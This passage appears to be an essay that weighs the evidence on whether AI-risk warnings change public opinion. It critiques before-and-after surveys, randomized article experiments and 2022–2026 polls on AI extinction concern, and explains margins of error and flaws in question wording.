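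Another 40 people answered the first survey but not the second. Some probably forgot, but others may have dropped out because they were unimpressed. If none of the 40 had changed their minds, the average rise would have been 4.4 points instead of 6.4.

Newcomers' estimates changed most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, 9 raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the 10 self-described experts, none raised their estimates and 2 lowered them. People who knew the subject well started with about the same estimates as people who didn't, which suggests that the experts had not already taken the argument into account. The talk may have persuaded those least able to find its flaws, but ten experts are too few to show that.

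When an event has more applicants than seats, organisers could easily create a control group by drawing lots for the tickets. They can then send the same questions to winners and losers a week after the event, when the speaker is no longer in the room. Anything else that happened that week will have affected both groups.

### Articles and videos from 2022 and 2023

The Existential Risk Observatory, which tries to raise public awareness of existential risks, began using before-and-after surveys in December 2022. In the first round, 500 Americans and Dutch people read an article or watched a video (Georgiadis, 2023). Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%.

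In April 2023 the Observatory tested seven more items on 350 Americans, 50 per item. Participants listed three events that could cause human extinction before and after seeing an item, and the Observatory counted them as more aware if they added AI to the list or moved it up. By this measure, 52% became more aware after an item from The Economist and about 30% after items from Fox News. More participants trusted The Economist, so the Observatory suggested that reputable outlets are more effective.

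That may be true, but these figures support it only weakly. With 50 people per item, the margin of error on the difference between two items is about 19 points, and the 22-point gap is between the best and the worst of seven. The items also differed in what they said and whom they interviewed. A researcher would have to print the same article under both outlets' names to find out whether the outlet matters.

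The measure also tends to overstate how many people were persuaded. Someone who has just spent ten minutes reading that AI could kill everyone will naturally think of AI when asked what could kill everyone, so the answer doesn't show whether the reading persuaded them or only reminded them of AI.

### Fear, hope and a reason to think regulation works

Random assignment deals with many of these problems. For a master's dissertation at Oxford, Johanna, who posted a summary under her first name, randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to four groups. One was a control group. The other three each read an article explaining that future AI could cause a catastrophe through misuse or by escaping control. One article focused on the dangers, one on promising efforts to reduce them, and one moved from fear to hope.

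The frightening article raised perceived risk the most. On a scale from 1 to 7, 9% of its readers rated existential risk at 7, compared with 2% of the control group, and its readers were a third as likely as the control group to choose 1. But they also found the article less credible, which reduced its effect.

All three articles increased support for a federal agency that would regulate AI as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. The hopeful article increased support the most, but the differences between the three were small enough to be due to chance. Johanna's analysis suggests that readers of the hopeful article were more inclined to think regulation would work, and that this mattered even more for their support than fear did. Fear mattered more for support of a six-month pause in AI development, which hopeful readers were less likely to favor.

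Johanna warns that she tested too many things without firm hypotheses. A member of the Existential Risk Observatory pointed out that each emotion had only one article, so some other feature of the text could explain the result. Johanna could randomly assign articles but not feelings, so the readers who reported fear may have been people who had worried about AI for years and would have rated the risk highly whatever they read. We can therefore be fairly confident that the frightening article raised perceived risk, but less confident that fear was the reason.

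The lesson about regulation is still worth trying. A speaker who wants a law could spend less time on how people might die and more on how an inspector would catch the problem.

### Does it matter if AI "thinks"?

Some critics object to warnings that describe AI in human terms because they expect words such as "thinks" and "decides" to give people an exaggerated idea of the technology. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 815 Americans between January and May 2026. Most read neutral articles about either chatbots or the systems that recommend films and products. One version of the articles said that nobody understood how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other said that nobody understood "the mechanisms behind them".

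The wording made little difference. Hou and colleagues compared the two versions on 13 measures, including fear of losing control and trust in safety tests. The evidence favoured no effect on 12 of them and was inconclusive on the other. A small effect could still exist, or build up over years of reading such language. A speaker who says once that a model "wanted" something has probably not misled his audience much, but he should still explain what he means.

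A fifth group of 97 people read what Hou and colleagues called the Doomsday packet, which contained excerpts from articles on catastrophic dangers. These readers became more negative about AI's effect on society and less confident that testing can make AI safe. The result on loss of control was inconclusive, though that is the subject one would expect such a packet to influence.

Hou and colleagues assigned the packets at random, but they compared the Doomsday readers' answers only with the same readers' earlier answers, so this part of the study is another before-and-after survey. They also used different questions about safety testing and loss of control the second time. If the later questions about testing invited more doubt, confidence would have fallen even among people who had read nothing. The researchers could check for this by comparing the fall with the change among readers of the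 neutral articles, who answered the same questions. The result on society is more reliable because it uses the same question both times.

### How long the effect lasts

None of these studies followed up with participants later. Kestin and Soares collected no names, so they could hardly have done so, and the Observatory says it measured only short-term effects. Hoes and Gilardi questioned people immediately after they read the headlines about extinction. Georgiadis mentions earlier research in which about half of such an effect persisted, but that is not evidence about AI.

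The Observatory's own figures are rough evidence that one good article is unlikely to change public opinion. In its April 2023 tests, between about 30% and 52% of people put AI on their list or moved it up after a single item. But among people who had read nothing before answering the same question, the share naming AI rose only from 12% in April 2023 to 15% a year later, even though newspapers around the world had reported the 2023 extinction statement in between. It is likely both that most Americans never read such an article as carefully as a paid participant would, and that many who did had stopped thinking about it by the next spring.

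A proper test would randomly assign people to read either a warning or an unrelated text, then question both groups a month later in a survey that seems to have nothing to do with what they read.

### One question asked five times

The Existential Risk Observatory's open question is useful because it doesn't mention AI. It asks people to list three events they believe could cause human extinction within the next 100 years, in order of probability. The answers "robots" and "computers" count as AI, but "technology" doesn't. The first two figures come from the Observatory's media tests, before participants had read or watched anything. Otto reported 24% in December 2025, and the latest figure comes from the Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*.

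| When | Share naming AI | Change in points | Margin of error on the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7% | | |
| April 2023 | 12% | +5 | 4.7 |
| April 2024 | 15% | +3 | 5.5 |
| December 2025 | 24% | +9 | 6.3 |
| By late August 2026 | 34% | +10 | 7.2 |

The margins of error assume 300 people each time, the sample size the Observatory gives. The rise from 7% to 34% is far too large to be due to chance, although the change from 2023 to 2024 could be.

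The title of the latest report adds that "the curve is steepening", but the apparent acceleration could easily be chance, and the text of the report calls this conclusion more speculative. On these figures, the share rose by about 0.45 points a month up to December 2025 and by 1.25 points a month after that. If the December sample happened to include slightly too few people who named AI, the earlier rise would look too slow and the later one too fast.

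"Aware" also overstates what the question measures. Someone who thinks extinction is practically impossible still has to write down three causes, and may put AI third because of a headline that morning. The participants came from Prolific, where many have probably answered other surveys about AI. Otto considered the method rough and didn't think 24% was very meaningful by itself. The trend is better evidence, since most of these faults were present each time the survey was run.

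General unease about AI levelled off after 2023, while the share of people who named AI as a possible cause of extinction doubled. Pew Research Center's *Growing public concern about the role of artificial intelligence in daily life* (2023) reports that 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI. Pew's figure was 37% in 2021 and 50% in 2025. Worry about one's own job hardly changed either. YouGov found 35% of American workers concerned about losing their job or hours to AI in July 2023, and much the same share each time it asked again. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI*, a review of polls, describes the evidence on changing attitudes as mixed, as one would expect if different worries change separately.

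### Did fear of losing control collapse?

Some campaigners, citing the Seismic Foundation, have repeated a claim that public concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years. If that were true, the warnings of those years would have failed badly, or even backfired.

Seismic's survey can't show this because it took place only once, in June 2025, with about 2,000 people in each of five countries. Trippenbach and colleagues, two of whom work for Seismic, write that concern about such scenarios was "holding steady" at around 60% in various polls.

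A fall this large can appear without anyone changing their mind. In the summer of 2025, Verasight's *People worry AI could dominate humans* reported that 69% of Americans were concerned about AI dominating humans, but the figure is 41% without the 28% who were only "somewhat" concerned. A writer who took the first figure from one report and the second from another would see a 28-point fall, even though both figures come from the same answers to the same question. The wording of the question can also change the result. Verasight's *People worry about losing human oversight of AI* reported that 85% of the same respondents were concerned about losing human oversight in AI use.

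Something like this may explain the 67% and the 36%, though that is a guess. Either way, there is no good evidence of a fall. "Holding steady" isn't firmly established either, because polls with different questions can agree on 60% by accident. To settle it, a pollster would have had to ask the same question in 2023 and 2025.

### The summer of 2026

The Hugging Face break-in in July and the warnings from Anthropic researchers in September probably had some effect on public opinion, but the polls are weaker evidence of a change than the headlines suggest.

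The Straits Times reported that 39% of Americans told Reuters/Ipsos in September that AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36% in August and the highest share since the poll first asked the question in March. The September poll had 1,277 respondents, which gives the 39% a margin of error of about 2.7 points either way. If the August poll was as large, the margin on the 36% is about 2.6 points. The margin on the difference is the square root of the sum of the two squared margins, or about 3.75 points, so the true change could be anything from a fall of nearly 1 point to a rise of nearly 7. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting a real rise of 3 points, Ipsos would need to poll about 4,000 people each month.

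Comparing different polls is worse. In October, 57% of Americans in another Ipsos poll said AI was bad for society, The Pulse of NH reported. That was 18 points higher than September's 39%, about three weeks earlier. But nearly everyone in the October poll chose between good and bad, whereas about half of the September respondents were unsure or gave no answer. Many of them would probably have said "bad" if pressed.

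It is safer to compare answers to the same question and then ask what happened in between.

| Question | Earlier | Later | What came between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will AI mean fewer jobs? | 64% yes, two years earlier | 71% yes, June 2026 | Neither the break-in nor the September warnings |
| What could cause human extinction? | 24% named AI, December 2025 | 34% named AI, by late August 2026 | The break-in, but not the September warnings |
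| Is AI's effect on society negative? | 36% yes, August 2026 | 39% yes, September 2026 | The September warnings, but not the break-in |
| Will AI do more harm than good in daily life? | "Little changed", March 2026 | 53% more harm, September 2026 | Both |

The first row, from a survey that TechSpot reported, shows that some worries were growing before the summer. Gallup also found that the share of adults under 30 who think AI does more harm than good rose from 27% in 2024 to 36% in 2025, and then to 47% in 2026. Attributing all of this year's increase to the break-in assumes that the earlier trend would otherwise have stopped.

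The ten-point change the Observatory measured is the best sign that events mattered. The Observatory suspects that faster progress in AI, the summer's rogue agents and the media attention they received caused it. That is plausible, but the two readings are about eight months apart, and Anthropic's announcement about Mythos also came between them.

Quinnipiac University Poll's comparison spans the whole period, and opinion had barely moved. But the question was about people's day-to-day lives, and a man who finds AI useful for his invoices may become much more afraid of runaway agents without changing his answer. The difference in questions could also explain why the findings are so different in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), which is based on a poll from 18 to 21 September. YouGov asked how serious the risks were, and 53% of Democrats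 but only 29% of Republicans called them very serious. With a gap that wide, a warning could alarm one party and annoy the other while the national average stayed the same. Other September figures can't show whether opinion changed because they are single readings, such as the 64% who told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast, reported in Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026).

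The evidence so far suggests that more Americans think of AI when they think of extinction than did a year ago, and the break-in may have contributed. The polls show no clear sign that the September warnings added to this, but they are too small to detect a modest effect.

The effect of news coverage is even harder to isolate, because nearly everyone learned of both the break-in and the warnings from the news. Comparing people who followed the story with people who didn't won't work either, since worried people have more reason to follow it. Researchers can make a better comparison when a story breaks during a survey. If a survey ran from 6 to 10 September, they could compare people who answered before Coxon's post on the 8th with those who answered after it. Almost nothing else would have changed in those few days, though people who answer promptly may differ from those who need a reminder.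 Pollsters often record the date of each interview, so somebody may already have the data.
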